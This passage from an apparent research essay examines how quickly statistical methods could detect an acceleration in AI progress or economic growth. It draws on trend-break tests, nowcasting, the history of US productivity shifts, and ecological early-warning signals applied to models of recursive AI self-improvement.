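Suppose the old trend is known exactly and the slope rises by *b* per reading at a known date, which puts a kink in the line. The *i*th reading after the kink then lies *b* × *i* above the old trend, plus noise with standard deviation *s*. The least-squares estimate of *b* gives later readings more weight because their gaps are larger. Its variance is *s*² divided by 1² + 2² + … + *n*². That sum is about *n*³/3, so the standard error of *b* is about

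*s* × √(3/*n*³).

For a 90 per cent chance that the estimate will exceed two standard errors, *b* itself must be about 3.3 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives the wait:

*n* ≈ 3.2 × (*s*/*b*)<sup>2/3</sup>.

The two-thirds power also appeared in the calculation by Li and colleagues for accelerating research.

If a monthly measure of AI capability used to double every seven months and now doubles every three and a half, its slope has risen by one-seventh of a doubling per month. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling, *s*/*b* is 3.5 and the wait is about seven months. If progress had sped up by only 50%, the wait would be about 12 months. Halving the change in slope makes the wait 1.6 times as long, whereas halving a shift in an average makes it about four times as long. Requiring three standard errors instead of two, to allow for repeated testing, lengthens the wait by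 only about a fifth.

Noise that persists from one reading to the next slows detection. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (1998), Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues derived a similar two-thirds rule for environmental data that accounts for this effect. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of *φ*, the time needed to detect a trend is multiplied by the cube root of (1 + *φ*)/(1 − *φ*). In one of their examples, with monthly noise of 10 per cent, a trend of 5 per cent a decade takes 16 years to detect if the readings are independent and 23 years if *φ* is 0.5.

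The rule doesn't hold if each shock permanently changes the level of the series, because the noise then accumulates along with the signal. A recession, for example, may leave output permanently on a lower path. The waits Van Norden reports for Canadian productivity fit this case better. Halving the rise in growth lengthened the wait from six quarters to about 20, whereas the two-thirds rule predicts nine or ten. AI capability could behave either way. An error in scoring one model doesn't affect the next model's score, but a lucky discovery does if later models inherit it.

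The old trend and the date of the kink are also uncertain in practice. Climate scientists have studied this problem closely because they want to know whether global warming has recently sped up. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) looked for changes of slope in temperature records up to 2023 and found none after the 1970s. They calculated that for a change in 2010 to be detectable in data up to 2024, the warming rate would need to have risen by at least 84 per cent. With data up to 2040, that threshold would fall to 39 per cent. Under the simple rule it would fall further, to 27 per cent, partly because the rule treats the old trend as exact. When Beaulieu and colleagues ignored the correlation between years, their model produced false breaks, including one in 2012.

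Removing a known source of noise can reveal a change sooner. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation on temperature and subtracted them. The unadjusted records did not show a change of slope with 95 per cent confidence, but all five adjusted records showed one in 2013 or 2014 with over 99 per cent confidence. The climate scientist Nathan Lenssen considers the methods generally sound but objects, in *How robust is our accelerometer* (2026), that the test treats the adjustments as exact, although some natural variability remains in the adjusted data. The 99 per cent figure is therefore probably too high. An economist who subtracted an estimate of the business cycle from productivity growth would also have to account for the uncertainty of that estimate in the test.

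### One kink or a steady curve

A test can reject a straight-line trend without identifying the shape that replaced it. Foster and Rahmstorf fitted both a line with one kink and a steady curve to temperatures since 1970, and both fit better than a straight line. For NASA's record, however, the kinked line gave a current warming rate of 0.36°C a decade and the curve gave 0.27°C. Slopes measured over moving ten-year windows agreed much better with the kinked line. A long history helps distinguish the two shapes, because a steady curve should already have bent in the older data.

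The comparison is much harder if the alternative is a growth rate that began to rise steadily at the same date as the supposed kink. Data from before that date fit both equally well. After it, the gap from the old trend grows in proportion to *i* for a kink and *i*² for a steadily rising growth rate, and these look very similar over a short stretch. The best-fitting *i*² curve reproduces 15/16 of the squared gaps that a kink creates, which leaves only 1/16 to tell the two apart. Since the evidence grows with *n*³, an observer needs about 2.5 times as many readings (the cube root of 16) to rule out the curve as to detect that growth has left its old trend.

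In the example of monthly AI capability, that means about 19 months instead of seven. The forecasts from the two shapes diverge well before then. If an observer fitted both shapes to the first seven months and extended them to the twelfth, forecast capability would be about three times the old trend with the kink and about 11 times with the curve.

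## Nowcasting, and how long past productivity shifts took to recognise

The first official estimate of US output in a quarter appears about a month after the quarter ends, and statisticians revise it for years. A nowcast, which estimates a quantity's current value before the official figure appears, can remove much of that initial delay. But economists took roughly four to six years to recognise each of the last three lasting changes in US productivity growth, and late publication accounts for only a few months of that time.

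### How a nowcast works

Figures on jobs, factory output and housing come out every month, while the quarter is still in progress. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) presents a model that uses about 200 such series for the US economy, from 35 releases a month. The series end at different dates. For example, a survey of firms covers the month in which it is published, while the industrial production figure covers the month before. Forecasters call this the "jagged edge" of the data.

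A few decades of quarterly output figures are far too little data to estimate a separate effect for each of 200 series. But most economic series rise and fall together, so the model assumes that a few common factors, *F*, drive them all. Giannone and colleagues used two:

series *i* = average<sub>*i*</sub> + *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*F*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub> + noise<sub>*i*</sub>.

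They estimated the sensitivities *a* and *b* from the period for which every series was complete. A Kalman filter, which revises an estimate whenever a new reading arrives, then works out the current values of the factors. If a series has no figure yet for the latest month, the model treats its noise as infinite, which gives it no weight. A regression on past data then converts the two factors into a nowcast of output growth.

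An example with one factor and two surveys shows how the updating step works. Suppose the factor's estimated value is 0, with a variance of 1, and each survey equals the factor plus noise with a variance of 3. The weight on a new reading is the factor's variance divided by the total variance, which is 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter. If the first survey reads 2, the estimate rises to 0.5 and its variance falls to 0.75. The forecast for the second survey is now also 0.5. If that survey reads 2 as well, it exceeds the forecast by only 1.5 and the weight is 0.75/3.75, or a fifth, so the estimate rises by 0.3 to 0.8.

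Forecasters call the surprise in a reading its "news". Each release changes the nowcast by its news multiplied by its weight, so they can see which release caused a revision. *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2005), an earlier version of the work, divided each release's contribution into a part due to its timeliness and a part due to its economic content. The two surveys in the example have the same content, so the first has more effect only because it came first.

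The timeliness of a release greatly affected how much it improved the nowcast. A group of releases that included the Philadelphia Fed's survey of businesses improved it most, because that group was the first to describe the current month. Industrial production added almost nothing, because earlier releases had already provided most of its information.

Giannone and colleagues compared the model's forecasts for 1995 to 2004 with a simple forecast that growth would equal its past average. The model did worse than the simple forecast in the first month of a quarter. It became more accurate once the second month's employment report arrived, and kept improving after that. Neither the model nor a panel of professional forecasters did better than the simple forecast for later quarters.

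### When the old relationships change

The model assumes that every series, once suitably transformed, fluctuates around a fixed average. After a lasting rise in growth, the model could still produce a high nowcast, because strong surveys and orders would raise its factors. But its forecasts for later quarters would return to the old average, as they would after a temporary boom.

The nowcast itself could also be too low if AI allowed firms to produce more with the same staff. Output would then grow faster while employment stayed flat, and a model fitted to decades in which jobs and output rose together would underestimate output. An observer could apply Page's rule to the errors, since a run of underestimates would suggest that the old relationships no longer held.

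Federal Reserve staff and professional forecasters both underestimated growth during the productivity boom of the late 1990s. The model of Giannone and colleagues showed no such bias, but they ran it on data as of March 2005, which included years of revisions unavailable to forecasters in the 1990s. Using the output figures available in the 1990s made little difference, but the other series were still the revised ones.

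Another remedy is to let the long-run growth rate change within the model. Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella did this in *Following the Trend* and report that their model detects shifts in long-run growth promptly and reliably in real-time data. Such a model still needs an assumption about how fast the long-run rate can move, and that assumption largely determines how quickly the model responds.

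### Revised data and missing hindsight

A data vintage is the version of a series that was available on a given date. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) collected the vintages of US labour productivity data that economists had each January. The January 1997 vintage put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.7 per cent. The figure for 1996 rose to 1.3 per cent in the January 1998 vintage and 2.5 per cent in the January 1999 vintage.

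Even revisions this large may not fully explain slow recognition. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) measured how much revisions contribute to errors in estimates of the output gap, the difference between output and its trend. Central banks use the gap to judge whether the economy is overheating. Estimating it requires estimating the trend at the very end of the series, as does detecting a takeoff.

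Orphanides and van Norden applied eight methods to the data available in each quarter from 1966 to 1997. They then repeated the estimates with the revised data published in early 2000, but cut the series off at the same quarter. The first two sets of estimates differ only because of data revisions. A third set used the whole revised series, so it differs from the second only because it includes later quarters. The table gives the typical size of each revision for four of the methods, as a percentage of output.

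| Method for the trend | Total revision | From revised data | From later quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodrick–Prescott filter (a smooth curve) | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Quadratic curve | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Straight line | 5.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |

The columns do not add up because these are root mean squares. Lack of hindsight was a larger source of error than data revisions for all four methods, and for three of the four more complex models. The fourth, which used inflation to help estimate the gap, was so unstable that both sources of error were large. Even perfect first estimates of output would therefore have left most of the error in place. Depending on the method, the real-time gap had the wrong sign in 22 to 49 per cent of quarters, judged by the final estimate.

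The straight-line method can make a regime change look like a temporary boom or slump. At the low point of the 1975 recession, it put output far below trend, but with hindsight the same method put output roughly on trend. The real-time line had extended the fast growth of earlier decades, so a lasting slowdown looked like an exceptionally deep slump. A takeoff would produce the opposite mistake, with faster trend growth at first looking like overheating.

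### Three changes in productivity growth

The dates below are approximate, because economists still disagree about when each change began.

| Change | Later dated to | Estimates caught up | Recognition lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 1973 | 1979 | about 6 years |
| Speed-up | 1996 or 1997 | 2000 or 2001 | about 4 years |
| Slowdown | about 2004 | late 2008, with doubts afterwards | at least 4 years |

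US output per hour grew by nearly 3 per cent a year before 1973 and by about 1.5 per cent a year afterwards. The best record of what economists believed at the time comes from the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president. The Council estimated trend growth at 2.8 per cent in 1970, then cut its estimate to 2.4 per cent in early 1974, 2.1 per cent in 1977 and 1.5 per cent in 1979. It responded early, but took about five more years to accept the full size of the slowdown.

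Orphanides and van Norden judged that before 1977 an analyst could not reasonably have added a 1973 break to the trend, and formal break tests gave a similar date. Edge and colleagues report that the economist George Perry was still very optimistic about trend growth in 1977. The delay probably had serious consequences. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) describes a widely held view that policymakers overestimated how fast the economy could grow and set interest rates too low, and that this contributed to double-digit inflation.

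The speed-up of the 1990s was harder to recognise because the first data were misleading. The next table compares successive figures for productivity growth in 1996 with estimates of long-run growth by the Council, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. All figures are percentages.

| Early in | Published growth for 1996 | CBO | Council | Forecasters | Simple filter |
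|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1998 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1999 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Much of the jump between 1999 and 2000 followed a major revision of the national accounts in late 1999. A change of method in that revision added 0.4 points a year to output growth for 1987 to 1994 but only 0.2 points for 1995 to 1998. It therefore raised estimates of long-run growth while slightly reducing the apparent speed-up. Anyone who compared a new estimate with an old one, without recalculating both from the same vintage of data, could have mistaken the change of method for faster growth.

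### Why forecasters were slow

The last column of the table shows a simple rule that Edge and colleagues used to imitate the forecasters. It is a Kalman filter with a single fixed weight, or gain, of 0.115:

new trend = old trend + 0.115 × (last year's growth − old trend).

If the estimated trend is 1.2 per cent and productivity grew by 2.8 per cent last year, the rule raises the estimate to 1.4 per cent. Applied to the data available each January, the rule closely reproduced the timing of the forecasters' changes, including their dip in 1997. With the revised data of 2004, its estimate would have risen only from 1.7 per cent in 1997 to 1.9 per cent in 2000, without the sudden jump. Until 1999 the published data contained hardly any evidence of a speed-up, so the forecasters were not ignoring it.

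But the rule would be slow even with perfect data. After a lasting change in growth, its estimate takes nearly six years to reflect half the change and about 19 years to reflect 90 per cent. A higher gain would make the estimate respond faster, but also make it more sensitive to noise. When Edge and colleagues tried a gain of about 0.22, the estimates fluctuated much more than the published ones.

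The right gain depends on how much trend growth normally changes from year to year compared with the noise. If annual noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gain of 0.115 is best when the trend typically moves by about 0.2 points a year. An observer who expected takeoff might think the trend could move by a point a year, which implies a gain of 0.48. That observer would register half of a lasting change in about a year, but their estimate would vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points even if nothing had changed, compared with 0.4 points at a gain of 0.115. Past data do little to settle which gain is right. Edge and colleagues cite a study of output growth whose 90 per cent confidence interval for the gain included zero, the value at which the trend never changes.

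### More series, faster answers and false alarms

Kahn and Rich tried to speed up recognition by using more than productivity data. In standard growth theory, the long-run growth rate is the same for output, real pay and consumption, each measured per hour worked. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) uses a switching model to estimate a trend common to all three, and includes changes in hours worked to help separate out the business cycle. In the 2006 estimates, the model's two states correspond to productivity growth of about 2.9 and 1.3 per cent a year.

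With data up to the end of 1998, the 2003 model gave a 69 per cent probability that the economy was in the high-growth state. The probability passed 90 per cent with one more quarter of data, and 95 per cent with data to the end of 1999. A version without pay and consumption data still gave a probability of about 50 per cent in 2002.

The extra series also caused more false alarms. The probability of a return to high growth reached 72 per cent in 1977, 82 per cent in 1986 and 67 per cent in 1992, but with hindsight all three fell to 10 per cent or less. These episodes tended to come during recoveries from recession, when productivity usually grows quickly for a while. An observer who waited for the probability to reach 90 per cent would have avoided all three false alarms and still recognised the speed-up with data to early 1999.

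This exercise gave the model two advantages. It used revised data, and it estimated the two growth rates from the whole period, including the boom it was supposed to detect. For the 2006 article, Kahn and Rich collected the data as they stood each August from 1993. The probability of high growth rose distinctly with the 1998 data and was close to its final value with the 1999 data. They concluded that the model would have given a preliminary sign within a year of the change and a conclusive one within two.

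That is about two years faster than the official forecasters, but Kahn and Rich already knew there had been a shift when they designed the model. The shift was also unusually easy for a two-state model to detect, because growth returned to about its pre-1973 rate.

The slowdown of about 2004 was a better test, because the model was already in use. In mid-2005, weak pay growth raised the estimated probability of low productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay upwards, and by November 2006 the probability was below 5 per cent. Kahn and Rich called the 2005 signal a "false alarm" and expected growth of nearly 3 per cent to continue. If the slowdown began around 2004, the signal was correct, and two years into the change the model assigned a probability of more than 95 per cent to the wrong answer. Van Norden's record of the model's estimates shows the reversal by late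 2008 and the later doubts. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues also found that US growth slowed before the recession that began in late 2007.

### Greenspan's judgement

The most famous early recognition of a productivity shift came from Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, rather than from a statistical model. In September 1996, unemployment was low and standard models implied that the Federal Reserve should raise interest rates to prevent inflation. Greenspan argued that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed, so the economy could expand without pushing up prices.

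Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in her speech *The AI Moment?* (2026) that Greenspan distrusted the official figures because they did not fit the surge in spending on computers. Data on individual industries and information from executives supported his view. For example, retailers were using software to hold less stock, and haulage companies were using GPS to make fewer empty trips. In *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*, Anderson and Kliesen (2010) found the same contrast in transcripts of the Fed's meetings, where reports from firms contained hints of a speed-up while the national figures showed little.

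Greenspan made his argument more than three years before the official forecasters made their largest upward revisions. It is less clear how soon after the speed-up began he made it. In the 2004 vintage of the data, productivity growth was 0.6 per cent in 1995 and 2.5 per cent in 1996, which would mean he recognised the speed-up almost immediately. But Daly cites research in which later revisions put the start before 1995.

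Like Kahn and Rich, Greenspan looked for evidence beyond productivity itself. His method is hard to turn into an alarm, though, because its false-alarm rate is unknown. Executives may be enthusiastic about many technologies that never affect national productivity, and nobody has counted those cases. Daly also notes that economists have credited the good performance of the 1990s to deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices as well as to computers.

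### Recessions as a comparison

Economists recognise recessions much faster than changes in productivity growth. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee sets the accepted dates for US recessions, took 4 to 12 months to announce the start of each of the four recessions between 1990 and 2020. It took 15 to 21 months to announce the end of each, partly because it waits to be sure that a recovery will last.

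The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster rule in 2019. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. The unemployment rate works well for this because it contains little noise and is published within days of the end of each month. The rule would have given an early signal in every US recession since 1970.

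In August 2024 the Sahm rule signalled a recession again, after the unemployment rate for July came in at 4.3 per cent, but output kept growing for the rest of the year. Sahm had warned that immigration was enlarging the labour force, so unemployment could rise without the job losses of a normal recession. A rule with an excellent record gave a false alarm because the relationship behind it had changed. AI could cause the same problem for any indicator that relies on the usual links between jobs and output.

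### The 1990s as a guide to AI

By 2026 the Federal Reserve faced a similar decision about AI, and many people looked to Greenspan for an answer. Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair that year, argued that an AI boom would raise the economy's capacity and so justify low interest rates. *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the comparison and warns the Fed against stifling a productivity revolution that official statistics register as higher costs. It also says a boom was already under way in the early 1990s but had not yet appeared in the data. The revised figures that Edge and colleagues used do little to support that date, showing growth of only 0.5 per cent in 1993 and 1.3 per cent in 1994.

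Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, has objected that Greenspan used the productivity argument to avoid raising rates, not to cut them (Fortune, 2026). The economist Dario Perkins added that supporters remember Greenspan's policy in 1995 and 1996 but overlook his policy in 1999 and 2000. Starting in mid-1999, the Fed raised its main rate from 4.75 to 6.5 per cent in less than a year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Kliesen and Anderson found that policymakers at first welcomed the productivity gains but later feared that the gains were making demand grow too fast.

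Goolsbee later argued that the Fed's response should depend on whether people have already recognised the change. According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), he saw room for lower rates if the gains came as a surprise, as in 1995. If people widely expected the gains to continue, as in 1999, he thought the Fed should watch for inflation and be readier to raise rates. People who expect higher incomes may start spending before the extra output exists.

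In a simulation by Edge and colleagues, long-term interest rates rose and investment fell sharply when everyone noticed a rise in trend growth immediately. When people learned of it gradually, investment and employment boomed. The early economic signs of a takeoff could therefore depend on how many people already believe in it.

Daly draws a more cautious lesson from the 1990s. She recommends looking at detailed data and talking to firms, but warns that there is no formula for choosing which data to follow and that the period offers no "playbook" for AI. In the 1990s, her colleagues found firms redesigning whole production processes around computers, as earlier firms had done with electricity. In February 2026, her example from finance was lenders automating steps in a loan application without changing the overall process. Most economy-wide studies had so far found little effect of AI on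 productivity growth.

The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* raises the separate concern that a central bank can judge the economy correctly and still miss a threat to financial stability. Greenspan was right about productivity, but the same years produced the dot-com bubble.

*AI Paradox* (Brault, Yang and Haghighi, 2026), a paper by Bank of Canada staff, proposes indicators for distinguishing structural change from an ordinary downturn as it happens. Structural change should leave many vacancies unfilled despite high unemployment, because the people losing jobs lack the skills that growing industries need. Long-term unemployment should rise in particular occupations, and wages and prices should rise mainly in industries that benefit from AI. A downturn should affect most industries at once. These indicators could help detect structural change, but they are weaker evidence that AI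 caused it, since a change in trade policy or energy prices could also move jobs between industries. Linking a shift to AI would require showing that it was concentrated where firms use AI most.

Brault and colleagues also explain why measured productivity might fall before it rises. Firms that adopt AI have to redesign work and retrain staff, and accountants often record this spending as a cost rather than an investment. They cite a study of US manufacturers in which firms that adopted AI became less productive at first and gained only later. During such a dip, a CUSUM tuned to detect faster growth would stay near zero, even if the investment that would later raise growth was already under way.

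## Early-warning signals from ecology

The methods in the previous sections can respond only after a series has begun to change. Ecologists have looked for statistics that change earlier, while a lake or a fish population still looks healthy. They measure how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances, because recovery should slow as some kinds of abrupt change approach. Most versions of takeoff probably would not produce this signal, and the others would leave too little time to measure it.

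### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

A shallow lake can stay clear while fertiliser washes into it, because underwater plants hold the sediment in place and keep nutrients away from algae. Above a certain nutrient level, the plants can no longer maintain the clear water they need and the lake turns murky. Algae and loose sediment then stop the plants from returning, so the lake stays murky even if nutrients fall back below that level. Dakos's 2011 thesis, *Expecting the Unexpected*, uses this example to introduce the theory of tipping points. Its chapter on the theory is based on a 2009 review by Marten Scheffer and colleagues.

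Dakos compares the lake to a ball in a valley that becomes shallower as nutrients build up, until the valley disappears and the ball rolls away. Mathematicians call this kind of disappearance a fold bifurcation. Its simplest equation is

*dx*/*dt* = *μ* − *x*²,

where *x* is the state of the system and *μ* is the remaining distance to the tipping point. While *μ* is positive, the system has a stable state at *x* = √*μ*. If something pushes *x* a small distance away from that state, the distance shrinks at the rate *r* = 2√*μ*. As *μ* falls to zero, so does *r*, and disturbances take longer and longer to fade. This is critical slowing down.

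The weather constantly disturbs a lake, so observers can see this without disturbing the lake themselves. If random shocks of constant strength *σ* hit the system and an observer takes readings Δ*t* apart, the correlation between neighbouring readings (the lag-one autocorrelation) is *e*<sup>−*r*Δ*t*</sup>, and their variance is *σ*²/(2*r*). As *r* approaches zero, the autocorrelation approaches 1 and the variance keeps growing. The table shows both for daily readings.

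| | Far from the tipping point | Near the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate *r* | 0.5 per day | 0.1 per day |
| Time for half of a disturbance to fade | 1.4 days | 6.9 days |
| Lag-one autocorrelation | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Variance | *σ*² | 5*σ*² |

Much of this change comes late. Because *r* is proportional to the square root of *μ*, it falls by only half while the system covers the first three quarters of the distance to the tipping point. It falls fivefold, as in the table, only once the system has covered 96 per cent of the distance.

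Dakos also describes two signs that do not depend on slower recovery. Fluctuations can become lopsided, because the system spends more time on the side nearer the tipping point. Strong shocks can also make the system flicker back and forth between the old state and the new one before it settles.

### Testing the signals on climate records and a lake

Researchers usually first subtract a smooth trend from the series, so they do not mistake a slow drift for larger fluctuations. They then calculate the variance and autocorrelation in a rolling window, often half as long as the series. To judge whether either indicator has risen, they use Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of all pairs of dates in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. A *τ* of 0.7, for example, means the indicator rose in 85 per cent of pairs and fell in 15 per cent.

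Dakos reports that autocorrelation increased before eight abrupt climate shifts in the Earth's past. But a climate record has no control group, so we cannot tell how autocorrelation would have behaved without a shift.

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) compared two nearby lakes. Largemouth bass, a predator, already dominated one lake, which the researchers left alone as a control. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the other, which held only 39 adult bass. The researchers added 12 bass to this second lake in the summer of 2008 and another 30 in 2009. By late August 2009, the bass had produced about 1,300 young. A year later, small fish were about as scarce there as in the control lake.

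Carpenter and colleagues measured chlorophyll, an indicator of algae, every day for three summers and calculated the warning signals over 28-day windows. In July 2009 the recovery rate in the altered lake was close to zero. At times in 2009 and 2010, the variance of chlorophyll was much higher there than in the other lake. These signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

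The experiment is good evidence that the indicators respond to a real loss of stability, but weaker evidence that they give advance warning, because the change was already under way when the indicators responded. Carpenter and colleagues describe their conditions as ideal because they changed the lake slowly, sampled it often and could compare it with a second lake that had the same weather.

### How often the signals are wrong

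In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) measured how often the indicators fail. For each of three data sets, they fitted one model of a stable system and another of a system approaching a fold. They simulated 500 series from each model, so they knew which series should set off an alarm. The table shows the share of approaching tipping points that each method detected, with false alarms in 5 per cent of the stable series.

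| Data set | Readings | Rising variance | Model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated animal population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core before a glaciation | 121 | 5% | 100% |

Rising variance was useless in two of the three data sets because it detected no more tipping points than an alarm that fired at random in 5 per cent of cases. To detect 90 per cent of tipping points in the ice-core simulations, it would have raised false alarms in 93 per cent of the stable series. The alternative method, which fits both models to each series and compares how well they explain it, performed much better, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same equations it was fitting.

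The usual significance test for Kendall's *τ* is unreliable here because it assumes independent values, and neighbouring windows share most of their data. With enough readings, the test will find a significant trend whether or not a tipping point is near. In one simulation of a stable system, autocorrelation rose with a *τ* of 0.7 by chance.

Testing the indicators on famous collapses makes them look better than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point, but 266 still collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more before these collapses than in the other simulations. A chance collapse usually happens through a run of declines, which raises both indicators.

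A researcher who studies only systems that collapsed can find "warnings" of events that nobody could have predicted. Testing an indicator only on technologies that later boomed would introduce the same bias. Fitting a model of an approaching fold produced no false signals in 266 cases, although Boettiger and Hastings caution that the bias may still affect this method.

Researchers can also train a neural network to distinguish simulated time series that are approaching a tipping point from stable ones. The network could detect patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss, but it learns only from the kinds of change in its training data. A network for detecting takeoff would therefore depend on the growth model used to generate its examples.

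### Stock market crashes

Stock markets have far more data than most ecosystems, so slowing down should be easier to find there if crashes are tipping points. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined daily closing values of the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They calculated each indicator in rolling 500-day windows and measured its trend over the 250 days before each crash. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all. Two other US indices and the main German and British indices also showed no slowing down.

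A falling recovery rate would have raised both indicators. If only the variance rises, it is more likely that the shocks are getting larger, so *σ* grows while *r* stays the same. Guttal and colleagues conclude that increasingly strong shocks probably caused the crashes, even though the markets were not close to a tipping point. By contrast, *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* treats crashes as critical transitions and looks for warnings in the changing structure of financial networks.

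Rising variance could still be a useful alarm even if the theory behind it is wrong. In 115 years of Dow data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 episodes in which variance rose with a *τ* above 0.9. They count nine as warnings of a crash or a smaller crisis and seven as false alarms. But one of the nine warnings began in June 1926, more than three years before the 1929 crash, and another in December 1995, more than four years before the dot-com crash. If a crisis has to follow within a year of the signal, the number of false alarms rises from seven to nine.

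### Would recovery slow before a takeoff?

No one appears to have published a test for critical slowing down in AI benchmarks, AI research records or economic data before a possible takeoff. The closest attempt, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), uses publication counts to look for AI research topics that are about to surge, with thresholds set on data from 2017 to 2021 and tested on later years. It presents the result as a screening tool and does not look for slower recovery. We can therefore only reason from the mathematics about whether a takeoff would show critical slowing down.

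Recovery can slow down only if the system has a stable state or path to return to after a disturbance. Ordinary exponential growth has no such path. A one-off jump in AI capability leaves capability permanently above the old trend, so the recovery rate is already zero and cannot fall further. If growth is faster than exponential, the gap between capability and the old trend widens.

A signal is more plausible if research becomes harder as it advances. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this case with a reproduction number *R*. This is the strength of the feedback from AI capability to AI research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When *R* is below 1, a small lead over the expected path fades, and when *R* is above 1, it grows. For *R* just below 1, the recovery rate is approximately

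*vh*(1 − *R*) / (1 + *vhRD*),

where *v* is the speed of progress, *h* is the rate at which research gets harder and *D* is the delay before an improvement speeds up further research. The recovery rate falls to zero at *R* = 1, just as it does at a fold.

Epidemics have a similar threshold. An outbreak dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average, but it does so more slowly as that number approaches one. Epidemiologists have tried to use this slowing as a warning. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, which reviews their work, notes that potential indicators tend to work well in some systems and poorly in others.

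Crossing *R* = 1 need not cause a sudden jump, because no stable state disappears as one does at a fold. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* points out that critical slowing down in physics is associated with continuous transitions. Burtsev expects that a system just past the threshold could look like one that was accelerating normally. Even a correct warning would therefore not show that an explosion was imminent.

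### Too little time to measure it

With Burtsev's illustrative numbers, the signal would be hard to use. In the scenario with feedback just strong enough to cross the threshold, *R* starts at 0.75 and passes 1 in less than three years. At the starting values, the recovery time (1/*r*), which is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its size, would be about 50 years. The system would cross the threshold long before anyone could measure how quickly it recovered. Slowing down is a useful warning only if conditions change slowly compared with the recovery time, and here they change much faster.

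Recovery could be quicker if research moved faster, but an observer would still need a lot of data. When readings are frequent, the standard error of a variance measured over a period *T* is about √(2/(*rT*)) of its value, where *r* is the recovery rate. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that *r* has halved, using a threshold of two standard errors, an observer comparing two separate windows would need each to last about 140 times the original recovery time. With a recovery time of six months, that is 70 years per window.

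More frequent readings would not shorten the wait much, because readings taken close together mostly contain the same information. This limits how much AI companies' detailed daily records can help. A company could log thousands of experiments a week and still see only a few independent disturbances in a year.

The existing applications involve very different timescales. *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* calculates its indicators over five-minute windows of 100 readings. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, which concerns a major system of ocean currents, finds that once a 50-year window is long enough to detect rising variance, detecting rising autocorrelation still takes about 75 years of data. Close to the tipping point, random fluctuations would on average tip the currents in less than 50 years.

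Observing many similar systems at once could shorten the wait. In principle, 100 independent research groups could provide as much evidence in nine months as one group would in 70 years. But AI companies copy one another's discoveries and hire one another's staff, so they are not independent. There is also no equivalent of Carpenter's second lake, which would be a society that experiences the same events without AI's growing influence.

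### Which kinds of takeoff could give a warning

A takeoff could resemble a fold if some bottleneck, such as a lack of capable robots, held economic growth at a low but stable rate. AI might gradually weaken the bottleneck until that slow-growth state disappeared. As the bottleneck weakened, growth would take longer to return to normal after each boom or recession, so researchers could look for slower recoveries in quarterly output or productivity growth. If the recovery time is now one quarter, each window would have to last almost 40 years. US quarterly output figures start in 1947, so they cover barely two windows, and many things other than AI changed between them.

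If the feedback threshold in Burtsev's model is the right description, an AI developer's unexpected gains and setbacks should take longer to fade near the threshold. To detect this, an observer would need a measure of research capability with the trend removed. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute because new models arrive irregularly, and interpolating between releases would create artificial autocorrelation, which is one of the signals the observer is looking for.

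A sudden cause would give no such warning. For example, if a company handed most of its research to a new AI system within a few weeks, *R* could jump from well below 1 to well above it. In Burtsev's model, a scientific breakthrough that opens new room for progress also raises *R* immediately.

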